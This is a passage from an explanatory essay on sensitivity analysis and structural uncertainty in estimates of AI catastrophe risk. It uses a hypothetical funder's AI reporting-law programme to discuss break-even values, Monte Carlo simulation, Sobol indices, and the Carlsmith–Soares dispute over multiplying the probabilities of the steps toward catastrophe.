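- a 0.5% baseline risk.

Each break-even value is a tenth of the group's figure, because the original estimate was ten times better than break-even. The calculation only restates that tenfold margin in different units, but this is useful because people can then judge whether the true value is above or below break-even without having to supply a range or a distribution.

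Most estimates of the baseline risk are above the break-even value. The surveyed AI researchers gave a median of 5%, and the expert panel gave 2% even for slow progress. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a final median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, which is below break-even. At 0.38%, the programme costs about $6,600 per life saved, so a funder who trusts the superforecasters on this question should buy nets instead.

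The 0.1% means that one such campaign in a thousand would produce a law that would not otherwise exist. People who have followed dozens of campaigns can at least argue about that. The 0.01% is harder to judge, because the two experts the funder asked said 1% and one in a million, which are a hundred times above and below 0.01%.

Jones published a break-even condition of his own. In his model, spending nothing is best when, roughly,

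ξ × T × W < 1.

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. W is the value, in years of GDP, of the lives saved by eliminating all the removable risk. His central figures are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. Halving ξ reduces this to 1.5, and some spending is still worthwhile. Halving the share of the risk that spending can remove has the same effect, because it halves W. If both are halved, the product is 0.75 and the best policy is to spend nothing. None of the eleven tests included two changes at once, so this result did not appear in any of them.

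Break-even values can mislead in the same way, because each assumes that the other inputs are right. Suppose the probability of causing the law is really 0.3% and the baseline risk is 2%. The law would then have to remove 0.083% of the risk for the programme to break even, which is more than eight times the 0.01% calculated above. A funder who doubts several inputs should recalculate each break-even value using cautious estimates of the others.

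Readers can also easily mistake a published threshold for the point where a project only equals malaria nets. Rethink Priorities' 2023 threshold of 1.5 basis points of risk removed per billion dollars marks a project as ten times as cost-effective as nets. In the model, $1,000 spent on nets produces the equivalent of 19 years of healthy life, and the same amount spent on a project at the threshold produces about 200. A project that removes about 0.15 basis points per billion dollars produces 13, so the point of equality must be a little above 0.15. Anyone who used 1.5 as the minimum for beating nets would reject projects that are several times as cost-effective as nets.

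The invented programme removes 2.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars. It would fall to the threshold of 1.5 if the probability of causing the law were 0.6% instead of 1%. But different sets of assumptions can reach the threshold, so it doesn't show which assumption matters. In one hypothetical project near the threshold, any effect has a 55% chance of being good, and the project removes 1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars if it succeeds. In another, the chance of a good effect is 90%, but the project removes only half as much. Rethink Priorities also assumed that every project reduces risk on average, so the threshold can't help decide whether a particular project would do more harm than good.

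### Random draws from every input

Monte Carlo simulation, named after the casino, varies all the inputs together.

1. The funder describes each input with a probability distribution, which states how likely each value is.
2. A computer draws one value at random for each input and calculates the result.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and reports how the results are spread.

This shows how often the programme would beat the alternative if the distributions were right. Suppose each input has a lognormal distribution, like the prior in the shrinkage calculation, and the middle 90% of each distribution spans a factor of 100. For example, if the median probability of causing the law is the group's 1%, nine draws in ten fall between 0.1% and 10%.

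A lognormal distribution has a long right tail, so its mean is higher than its median. The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the input's natural logarithm. If the input's 90% range spans a factor of 100, σ is ln(100) / 3.29, or about 1.4, and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. Multiplying three independent inputs of this kind also multiplies these ratios, so the mean of the product is about 19 times its median.

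The funder therefore needs to know whether the group's figures are medians or means.

| Result | If the group gave medians | If the group gave means |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the product | 50 in 100 million | 2.6 in 100 million |
| Mean of the product | About 950 in 100 million | 50 in 100 million |
| Cost per expected life saved | About $26 | $500 |
| Share of draws that beat malaria nets | 83% | 40% |

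An expert who says "1%" may mean that the true value is as likely to be above 1% as below it, which makes the figure a median. But if the expert would bet on the law at those odds, the 1% is a mean, because the odds a person will bet at already average over everything they are unsure about. Most people have never thought about the difference, so the funder has to ask which one the expert means.

If nobody can say whether the figures are means or medians, it is safer to treat them as means. Treating them as medians makes the programme look better the less anybody knows about it. If the 90% ranges spanned a factor of 1,000 instead of 100, for example, the mean would be about 750 times the median and the cost per life would fall below a dollar, even though nobody had learned anything in the programme's favour.

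Real survey answers can be lopsided too. Jones notes that when AI researchers were asked several versions of a question about existential risk, the median answer was 5% or 10%, while the mean was above 10%. That gap reflects disagreement between people rather than one person's uncertainty, but using the mean instead of the median still raises the estimate.

If the inputs are independent and the group's figures are means, the simulation gives the same $500 that the funder calculated by hand, because the mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means. The simulation also shows that 60% of the draws fall below break-even, so the average depends heavily on a minority of very favourable draws. This doesn't make the programme a bad choice for somebody who maximises expected value.

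The result also depends on what the funder averages. With the group's figures as medians, dividing the cost by the average number of lives saved gives $26 per life. Calculating the cost per life in each draw and then averaging gives about $9,500, which makes the programme look worse than nets, because a few draws with almost no benefit have an enormous cost per life. The funder wants to know how many lives the money saves on average, so $26 is the answer that follows from these assumptions.

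A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 100%. When the median is 5%, about one draw in 60 puts the baseline risk above 100%, and these impossible draws supply nearly a quarter of that input's mean. Resetting them to 100% lowers the mean of the product by about 12%, which is small compared with a factor of 19 but would matter more with wider ranges. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead fits experts' estimates with beta distributions, which always stay between 0% and 100%.

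### Inputs that move together

The simulation so far assumes that the inputs are independent of one another. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it from defenders.

Two of the invented programme's inputs could easily move in opposite directions, because a law with few requirements is easier to pass but removes less of the risk. If the logarithms of those two inputs have a correlation of −0.5, the mean of the product falls to 38% of its former value, and the cost per life rises from $500 to about $1,300. On the other hand, frightening evidence about AI could raise both the baseline risk and the chance that a campaign succeeds. A correlation of +0.5 between the latter two would lower the cost to roughly $200 per life.

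Modelling every such connection soon becomes impractical. Three inputs have only three pairs, but Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45. Each pair adds a correlation to estimate, and they warn that these estimates can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling the connections.

One way around the problem is to ask a single question about related uncertainties. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents models of nine kinds of attack, in which the attacker must succeed at every step. An attacker may have to use the same tactic several times, such as moving from one computer to another, and a method that worked once will probably work again. The researchers therefore asked experts for one probability that the attacker succeeds every time. Similarly, the invented funder could describe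 a specific bill and ask the expert how likely it is to pass, which would fix the bill's strength in advance.

Jones also simulated his model with 10 million draws. In a third of them the best policy was to spend nothing, a result that never appeared in his one-at-a-time tests. The average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP, about half the 15.8% from his central assumptions. His model isn't a simple product, so putting average inputs into it doesn't give the average result. His conclusion that substantial spending is usually justified still held, since the best policy in 65% of the draws was to spend at least 1% of GDP.

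The simulation's results still depend on the ranges chosen for its inputs. When extinction risk was drawn uniformly from 0% to 2%, average spending was 8.1% of GDP, and 33% of draws had no spending. Raising the upper limit to 10% increased the average to 20.7% of GDP and reduced the share of draws with no spending to 13%. Drawing 10 million times makes the average precise, but it provides no evidence about which upper limit is right.

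### "Dissolving" AI risk

The best-known attempt to apply this method to AI risk is *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022), an entry in a contest run that year by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. The fund put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if somebody invents AGI, and said that a figure below 3% would greatly change its plans. The paper estimated 1.6%.

Froolow, a health economist, took a six-step model from an earlier report and surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The respondents gave a probability for each step, assuming the previous steps had happened.

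| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI encounters inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly everyone permanently | 57.0% |
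| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These averages multiply to 18.7%. The survey's direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2%, so the two approaches gave roughly similar results.

Froolow then drew a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six numbers, repeating this 5,000 times. A single very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers at other steps can't offset it, because no probability can exceed 100%. About half of the products were below 3%. Their ordinary mean was 9.6%, but his headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds.

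A commenter objected that the 1.6% contradicted the rest of the results. The simulation gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%. Even if the risk were zero in every other case, the overall probability of catastrophe would be at least

0.076 × 0.35 = 0.0266,

or about 2.7%. Nobody who accepts the simulated distribution can consistently bet on catastrophe at 1.6%.

Froolow replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and that his main point was the shape of the distribution. He compared it to buying a house in a neighbourhood where a bad electrician wired some of the houses. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. An owner who knows only the average risk might buy expensive insurance. But once the owner knows that there are two kinds of house, it makes sense to find out who did the wiring, then either replace the wiring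 or stop worrying.

That is a good reason to look at the whole distribution when somebody can find out more before acting. But it doesn't answer the objection, because an owner who has to insure the house today still needs the average. The invented funder needs it too. If it took its baseline risk from this simulation, it should use 9.6%, which gives a cost of about $260 per life. Using 1.6% would give about $1,560. Both are lower than the cost per life for nets, so this dispute wouldn't change the decision.

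Mixing different people's answers is a more serious problem, because it treats the six steps as independent. Another commenter imagined an optimist who gives 10% at every step and a pessimist who gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking one of their two answers at random for each step gives an average product of only 2.6%. Most of these mixtures combine optimistic answers with pessimistic ones, which neither person would do.

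The effect in the actual survey was smaller but still large. When Froolow kept each respondent's six answers together, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, though the two figures aren't perfectly comparable because some respondents skipped questions. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%.

The headline estimate of 1.6% also depended on a few extreme answers. At a commenter's suggestion, Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, and the estimate rose to about 7%. He called this an important limitation that he had overlooked. All these tests kept the same six steps, and he left most questions about the steps themselves to a second study.

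### Variance-based analysis

A simulation shows how widely the results vary, but not which inputs are responsible. Variance-based analysis divides up the variation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the measures are called Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order index is

Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y),

where E[Y|X] is the average result for a given value of X. With independent inputs, this is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody told you the exact value of X. The total index also includes the effects that X has in combination with other inputs. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if you knew everything except X.

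Saltelli recommends this kind of global analysis in place of one-at-a-time tests because it covers the corners of the cube as well as the middle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies it to whether AI progress will lead to an intelligence explosion. The model has six uncertain inputs, and each draw ends in either an explosion or no explosion. If a share p of the draws end in an explosion, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). Each input's index is the share of this variance we would expect to remove by learning that input's exact value while the others stayed uncertain. The paper uses the indices to suggest where research and policy attention should go.

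The indices depend on what the funder counts as the result. The following figures are for the invented programme, where each input has the group's number as its median and a 90% range spanning a factor of 100.

| Result being analysed | Index | Value for each of the three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the product | First-order | 33% |
| The product itself | First-order | 1.7% |
| The product itself | Total | 86% |
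| Whether the programme beats malaria nets | First-order | 18% |

All four are correct. The variance of the product comes mostly from rare draws in which all three inputs are high. Knowing one input barely helps predict whether such a draw will occur, so the first-order index is only 1.7%. But the product can't be enormous unless all three inputs are high, so the total index is 86%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each input then accounts for a third of the variance.

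The last row is the most relevant to a funder choosing between the programme and nets, because it concerns that decision. But it doesn't distinguish a narrow win from an overwhelming one, or show whether learning an input would be worth the cost. In estimates based on the raw product, rare draws also have so much influence that two runs of 10,000 draws can give noticeably different indices.

The three inputs score the same in every row because the funder gave them equally wide ranges. If the range for the share of the risk spanned a factor of 10,000 instead of 100, its index for the logarithm would rise from a third to two thirds. For a simple product, then, this method has the same limitation as the tornado chart, and the more elaborate mathematics may make it harder to notice. The method is more useful for a model like Jones's, where one input's effect depends on the values of the others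 and nobody can work out the ranking by looking at the ranges.

The hypothetical funder can learn most of what it needs from the three break-even values and from checking what happens when two inputs are wrong at once. Simulation becomes worthwhile if the funder has evidence for the inputs' distributions or can describe how the inputs are correlated.

Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis as a partial check on AI risk models, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to test them against. If a large change in one input barely affects the result, an error in that input matters less. If the ranking of the inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least consistent. They caution that a model can pass both tests and still misrepresent the real risk.

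## When the structure of the model is what is wrong

Sensitivity analysis can expose a bad decision only if some combination of the inputs it tries would lead to a better one. It can therefore miss five kinds of mistake, however many combinations it tries.

| Mistake | How it could affect the invented programme |
|---|---|
| A missing path to harm or benefit | Other countries may copy the law, which would reduce the risk further |
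| A wrong sign | The law may push AI development into countries with weaker rules |
| A hidden common cause | A government careful enough to pass the law may be careful enough to avoid the catastrophe without it |
| An outcome with no upper limit | If the funder counts future people, the result may depend on the largest population it allows for |
| A possibility nobody has thought of | By definition, nobody can give an example |

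More accurate inputs don't repair such a model. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that estimate hidden conditions, such as the state of an economy. If the list of possible conditions leaves out an important one, the agent's conclusions can be misleading even when its inference is otherwise accurate, and better calibration won't help.

In the simplest case, the group's estimate is a × b × c, where a is the probability that the programme causes the law, b is the share of the risk that the law removes, and c is the baseline risk. All three inputs are positive, so their product is positive for every combination of values, whether or not the inputs are correlated. The average of any number of these products is positive too. A tornado chart, a break-even calculation or a simulation with 10 million draws could therefore show that the programme does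 too little good, but not that it does harm.

The funder could fix this by letting b go below zero, but that changes the model, and people would only do it if they already suspected that the law might backfire.

### A law that moves development abroad

Suppose a colleague of the funder does suspect it. She thinks that companies will respond to the law by moving their riskiest work to a country that doesn't require reports. In her relocation model, the law raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.05% of its value, from 5% to 5.0025%. The programme's effect is then

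0.01 × (−0.0005) × 0.05 = −0.00000025,

or 2,000 expected deaths, compared with 4,000 expected lives saved in the original model.

If the funder gives the relocation model a weight of w, the programme's expected cut in the risk, in units of 1 in 10 million, is

5(1 − w) − 2.5w = 5 − 7.5w.

The break-even value is 0.5 in the same units, so the programme matches malaria nets when w is 60%. Nets are better when w is higher than that, and the programme does more harm than good when w is above two thirds. All the tests of the original model in effect kept w at zero.

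The 0.05% is as much a guess as the group's own numbers. If the law instead raised the risk by 0.1% of its value, the limit would fall from 60% to 45%.

The expected value of other AI policies could also change sign. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one disaster can make another more likely. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted parties could help against some risks, but preventing a few people from gaining too much power calls for the opposite policy, distributing AI widely and being open about how governments and companies use it. A model that includes only one of these disasters will always give a positive expected value to the policy that addresses it.

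Measuring only one outcome can also hide a reversal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates biological survival from the capacity of civilisation and from people's ability to make meaningful choices. A policy could improve the odds of survival while making a permanent dictatorship more likely. The invented programme's model counts only deaths, so such a policy would score as a pure success.

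### Carlsmith's six steps and Soares's objection

The six-step model in Froolow's survey came from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that Carlsmith (2021) wrote at Open Philanthropy. The report estimates the chance that, by 2070, people permanently lose control to AI systems that seek power. As in the survey, the probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, filled in his own numbers when he reviewed the report.

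| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
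| This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith also varied his inputs, getting about 1% with low values for every step and about 40% with high values. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He also calls his estimate a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six steps don't occur. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods in this field may also give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong.

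Soares's main objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* is to multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Soares argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain avoid extreme probabilities. If they give about 50% to each of n steps, the product is about 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. The answer then depends mainly on how many steps someone divides the argument into. Carlsmith's tests could not reveal this, because they all kept six steps.

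The answer also depends on whether the requirements listed are for catastrophe or for survival. Soares imagines someone who thinks humanity needs three things to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend), and a competent research community. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% look moderate, but they multiply to only a 22.5% chance of survival. Someone who accepted both this list and Carlsmith's would give 5% to catastrophe and 22.5% to survival, leaving 72.5% unaccounted for.

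Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. If it still had a 40% chance in that case, its overall chance would be

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4 = 0.535,

or more than half. He added that some claims really do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. The task is to find the steps that an outcome actually requires, and neither a long list nor a short one is always right.

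In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares gave a longer list of things that must go right to avoid ruin, and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. The blogger titotal objected in a comment that the list relies on the unstated assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. A list of this kind can omit premises just as easily as a list of necessary failures can.

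### Common causes

Soares also argues that the steps probably share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is careless about AI, in which case each of six failures has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise the world is careful, and each failure has a 10% chance. Seen separately, every failure has a 50% chance, and six of those multiply to 1.6%. The correct probability is

(0.9^6 + 0.1^6) / 2 ≈ 0.27,

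or 27%, which is 17 times as high. All six separate probabilities were right, so checking them again would not have found the mistake.

Multiplying the probabilities still works if each one takes the earlier failures into account. After the first failure, the world is 90% likely to be careless, so the second failure has an 82% chance instead of 50%. For the last few failures, the chance is almost 90%. Carlsmith intends his numbers to work this way, but he admits that people find it hard to fully imagine what they would believe after several steps had already happened.

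Carlsmith and Soares mostly agree about this in principle. Carlsmith suggests very fast AI progress and general incompetence as possible common causes, but he doubts that the technical difficulty of alignment has much to do with when AI arrives. Soares accepts that the successes on his list are correlated, so humanity's chances are better than the product of their individual probabilities. He says that however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

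The number of steps seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Soares gets 69% with Carlsmith's six steps and 77% with a three-step version, so changing the structure raised his estimate by eight percentage points. Most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes from the probabilities they assign to the steps. Carlsmith's answer for three steps is also about 5%, though that is weak evidence, since he tried to keep his versions consistent. Froolow's survey is better evidence. People's average answers to six similar steps multiplied to 18.7%, far above the 1.6% Soares would expect from people merely trying to look uncertain.

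A funder can check for the problem by asking experts to list what must go wrong for a catastrophe and what must go right to avoid one, with a probability for each item. If the products of the two lists' probabilities add up to far less than 100%, at least one list includes conditions that its outcome doesn't need, or some of the probabilities are too low.

The invented programme also has a common-cause problem. Its cost per life falls from $500 to about $36 with Soares's 69% as the baseline risk. But if the risk is that high because institutions are incompetent, the agency that receives the incident reports is probably incompetent too, and the law removes less than 0.1% of the risk. The original model doesn't link the baseline risk to the share of it that the law removes.

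### Layers of protection

Another way to model AI risk is to count the defences against it. In the Swiss cheese model, each defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) mentions this model when it suggests not relying on a single line of defence.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses four layers of this kind. Humanity survives if AI never becomes extremely powerful, if people ban the research, if powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or if people can detect and disable dangerous systems. A catastrophe requires all four to fail.

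In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on that article, Grossi (2025) warns about the limits of such "linear" models. He argues that for someone who has no idea how well the layers work, the relationships between them make catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

Three people could each say that they have no information and are just being neutral, yet get different probabilities of catastrophe because they arrange the model differently. The first gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of failing and gets 6.25%. The second groups the layers, since the first two are ways to avoid having extremely powerful AI and the other two are ways to survive it. This person gives such AI a 50% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of destroying humanity if it arrives, and gets 25%. The third treats the four survival stories and the catastrophe as five equally likely outcomes and gets 20%.

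Grossi adds that two other kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate like this. Option uncertainty usually means not knowing what an action would lead to, even in a known situation. State-space uncertainty means not knowing whether the list of possible situations is complete. In the relocation model, the funder's colleague noticed a response to the law that nobody had listed, and she may have missed others.

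### A race between alignment and catastrophe

In his second study, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, Froolow kept most of the steps in Carlsmith's six-step model but questioned its assumption that the timing of events doesn't matter. Somebody might solve alignment, or a nuclear war might occur, before AI causes a catastrophe, and either event would prevent the AI catastrophe.

Froolow restructured the model to simulate which of three events would happen first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or some other catastrophe, such as a pandemic, permanent totalitarian rule or people deliberately using AI for mass killing. He ran the simulation thousands of times, drawing the dates from a survey he had conducted in 2022. He held the probability of each step at its survey average, so that any change in the result would come from the structure. The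 estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The median survey answers put catastrophe in 2054 to 2057 and alignment in 2060. A model that used only those medians would have alignment arriving too late every time. But about 20% of the answers put alignment strictly before catastrophe, and modeling the two dates as a race lets those answers have some effect on the result.

The study's figures show that including time lowers the risk by about 32%. One sentence calls this an "approximate 30% increase", but the rest of the study describes it as a fall. The fall isn't all good news, because part of the probability moved to other catastrophes, such as nuclear war.

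The exact size of the fall is unreliable. Froolow says that he is not an expert on AI risk or on surveys, that some of his questions were ambiguous, and that he didn't specifically ask about catastrophe by 2070. When people gave no date for alignment, he assumed they thought it was impossible. He also treated alignment as a single event that removes the entire risk, although a partial solution might prevent a catastrophe, or progress might come in stages. He doesn't claim that his model is better than Carlsmith's for every purpose, since a more detailed model can go wrong in more places. His main claim is that people have worked much harder on the numbers in AI risk models than on the structure, and a drop of a third from one change supports it.

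The lower risk itself matters little for the invented programme, because cutting the 5% baseline by a third would raise the cost per life only to $750. The more interesting results from Froolow's model are that inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI, and that each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future. He isn't confident that the model can support the second figure. If it is even roughly right, a law that delayed AI by 18 days would do as much good as the 0.005-point cut in risk that the group claims for its law.

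The group's model leaves out delay, so varying its inputs would never reveal this benefit. Delay can also do harm if it holds back only some developers. Froolow mentions an unresolved debate about whether a pause by American companies alone would raise or lower the risk, and a similar question arises in the relocation model.

### Risk after the danger has passed

The funder has so far counted only people alive today. If it also counts the future, the value of preventing a catastrophe this century depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for Rethink Priorities, built a general model of this. In year t, humanity goes extinct with probability r_t, and otherwise it survives and gains value v_t. The expected value of the future is

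Σ v_t × (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) … (1 − r_t),

where the sum runs over all the years. An action that changes the risks is worth the difference it makes to this total.

One of his examples is an action that halves the risk for five years, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Every year has the same value, about that of 8 billion people alive today. The annual risk is 0.2229% for a century and 0.01% after that. (The higher risk gives a one in five chance of not surviving the century, though he describes this as the chance of surviving it.) The table compares this pattern, often called a time of perils, with risks that never change.

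| Annual risk this century | Annual risk afterwards | Value of halving the risk for five years, in years of present value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 2.5 |
| 0.2229% | 0.2229% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 0.2229% | 0.01% | 29 |

If the risk is constant over time, its size hardly affects the value of halving it, because two effects cancel. When the risk is higher, halving it saves the world more often, but the world won't last as long afterwards. Somebody who tested only the size of the risk would miss that halving it is more than 11 times as valuable if the danger falls after a century.

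Muñoz Morán also considers risks that decay gradually and "great filters", which are exceptionally dangerous hurdles that humanity has to get past. He lets value grow over time, for instance because people settle other planets.

His model includes how long an action works, which he calls its persistence. In the example, halving the risk for 50 years would be worth about 290 years of present value, ten times as much as halving it for five. He mentions a bill restricting the computing power available for AI, which the next government might overturn after five years. The invented programme's model doesn't account for repeal. If the 5% risk were spread evenly over 50 years and the law lasted only five, the law would remove a tenth of the risk the group claims it would, and the programme would only break even.

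The general formula also works for actions that raise the risk. Muñoz Morán's example is an action that makes nuclear war more likely by adding to political instability. But he restricts the rest of the report to actions that do no harm, so a funder who used his results for the reporting law would still have to handle the relocation model separately.

### Losses without an upper limit

An average can be infinite even when every possible outcome is finite. Suppose losses ten times as large are always a tenth as likely. Each tenfold step then adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. If losses ten times as large are instead half as likely, each step adds five times as much as the one before.

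In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed how this could happen with climate change. Limited data leaves people unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and averaging over that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than a normal distribution implies. Weitzman also assumed, as economists often do, that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these assumptions, the expected value of guaranteeing people one more dollar in the future is infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. Changing the estimate of the most likely warming doesn't make the value finite, because the infinity comes from the shape of the extreme end of the distribution.

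Critics mostly attacked the assumption about the value of a dollar. William Nordhaus pointed out that it implies unlimited spending to avoid even a tiny chance of extinction, though nobody accepts unlimited spending to prevent asteroid impacts. Robert Pindyck argued that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, more extreme outcomes don't necessarily justify more spending. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange noted that the infinite value applies only to the first dollar. Once people have secured some minimum for the future, the next dollar has a finite value, so the theorem doesn't imply that they should give up everything.

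These criticisms remove the infinity, but the answer can still depend heavily on the limit somebody chooses. The invented programme avoids the problem because at most 8 billion people can die, but a funder that counts future people has to set a new limit. With the 100 trillion future lives from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the programme would save an expected 50 million lives. With Bostrom's 10^52, it would save an expected 5 × 10^45. Both figures are finite, but the gap between them can still leave the funder without a usable estimate.

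### Building and averaging rival models

The most direct remedy is to build a second model, preferably with somebody who disagrees with the first. Jackson and colleagues found growing agreement among the 22 experts at their workshop that the field will need many models instead of one. They argue that similar results from models with different assumptions deserve more confidence, and that when the results differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter most. Similar results justify less confidence if the modellers all copied the same six steps.

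Models can also give different estimates of an effect's size and still rank the options in the same order, which may be enough for a decision. The invented funder can't rely on this, because the original model ranks the programme higher and the relocation model ranks nets higher.

Bayesian model averaging combines the results, giving each model a weight that depends on how well it has predicted the evidence. Suppose the funder starts with equal weights. It then looks for signs that companies are preparing to move in the year after a legislator introduces the bill. If the original model gives a 90% chance of seeing no such signs and the relocation model gives 30%, a quiet year reduces the weight on relocation to

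0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 25%.

The programme would then save 2,500 expected lives, at $800 each.

According to Jackson and colleagues, this kind of averaging has given weather forecasters well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges. Forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, but nobody can score models of AI catastrophe that way, so the weights come mostly from judgement. For the invented law, the funder can at least look at where companies moved after earlier regulations, but that won't show how much relocation changes the risk of catastrophe.

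An average also hides disagreement between the models. At equal weights, the programme saves an expected 1,000 lives at $2,000 each, a result that neither model predicts. A reader who saw only this result would not know that half the weight was on a model in which the programme kills people.

### Allowing for errors nobody has found

An analyst can add a discrepancy term to a model instead of building another complete one. The term is an allowance for the difference between the model's answer and the truth. In health economics, Mark Strong and his colleagues have added such terms to the steps inside a model, where the possible size of the error may be easier to judge.

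For the invented programme, the funder could replace the 0.1% share of the risk with 0.1% + d, where d stands for everything the group left out. If d follows a normal distribution with a mean of −0.03% and a standard deviation of 0.1%, the law removes 0.07% of the risk on average and the cost per life is about $710. The law also increases the risk in about 24% of draws, which the original model could not produce. The weakness of this method is that d is another unsourced number, since people have to guess the size of mistakes they haven't identified.

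A break-even calculation asks for less. Suppose the funder gives 50% to the original model, 20% to relocation, and leaves 30% for possibilities that neither covers. If x is the average number of lives saved in those other cases, the programme saves

0.5 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.3x = 1,600 + 0.3x

expected lives. It falls below the 400 lives that nets would save only if x is below −4,000. The unknown possibilities would have to do as much harm, on average, as the group claims the programme does good. This is the argument-error formula with an extra model in it, and it works only for somebody who can say whether such harm is likely.

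Lohn suggests keeping the 30% visible by recording ignorance as a third number beside the evidence for and against a catastrophe. If an expert gives 20% for and 80% against, but the analyst thinks the expert is only 30% reliable, the result is 6% for, 24% against and 70% ignorance. The invented funder could treat a model the same way. This method avoids the assumption, made in averaging, that the missing possibilities resemble the known ones, but it doesn't produce an expected value.

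### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and others developed at the American research organisation RAND, starts from the options instead of the probabilities.

1. List the available options.
2. Calculate how each option performs under many combinations of models and inputs, without first deciding which combinations are likely.
3. Find the conditions in which a promising option does badly.
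4. Change the option to protect against those conditions, and test it again.

Analysts often compare options by regret, which is how much worse each does than the best available option under the same conditions. Suppose the funder asks the group for a revised bill that covers any AI system sold in the country, wherever its developer is based. Companies would then gain little by moving, but the bill would be harder to pass. Suppose it would save 2,400 expected lives if companies would have stayed anyway, and none if they would have moved.

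| Option | Lives saved in the original model | Lives saved in the relocation model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the original bill | 4,000 | −2,000 | 2,400 |
| Buy malaria nets | 400 | 400 | 3,600 |
| Fund the revised bill | 2,400 | 0 | 1,600 |

The revised bill isn't the best option in either model, but it has the smallest regret. It also beats nets until the weight on relocation reaches 83%, compared with 60% for the original bill. The choice between the two bills isn't robust, because it depends on how likely relocation is. But the revised bill is less vulnerable to a wrong estimate of that likelihood, and the funder would not have found it by averaging the two models.

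The method can only search the models that somebody has put in. Adding or removing an option can also change the regret of all the others. If the conditions include very unlikely ones, a rule that minimises the largest regret will give them as much influence as likely ones. The funder often ends up needing the probabilities it set aside at the start.

### When to report the models separately

A reader can decide whether one combined estimate is good enough by comparing the spread of results within each model to the gap between models. If the gap is larger, the author should report the models separately.

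For the invented programme, suppose the baseline risk is equally likely to be 2%, 5% or 10%.

| Baseline risk | Lives saved in the original model | Lives saved in the relocation model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | −800 |
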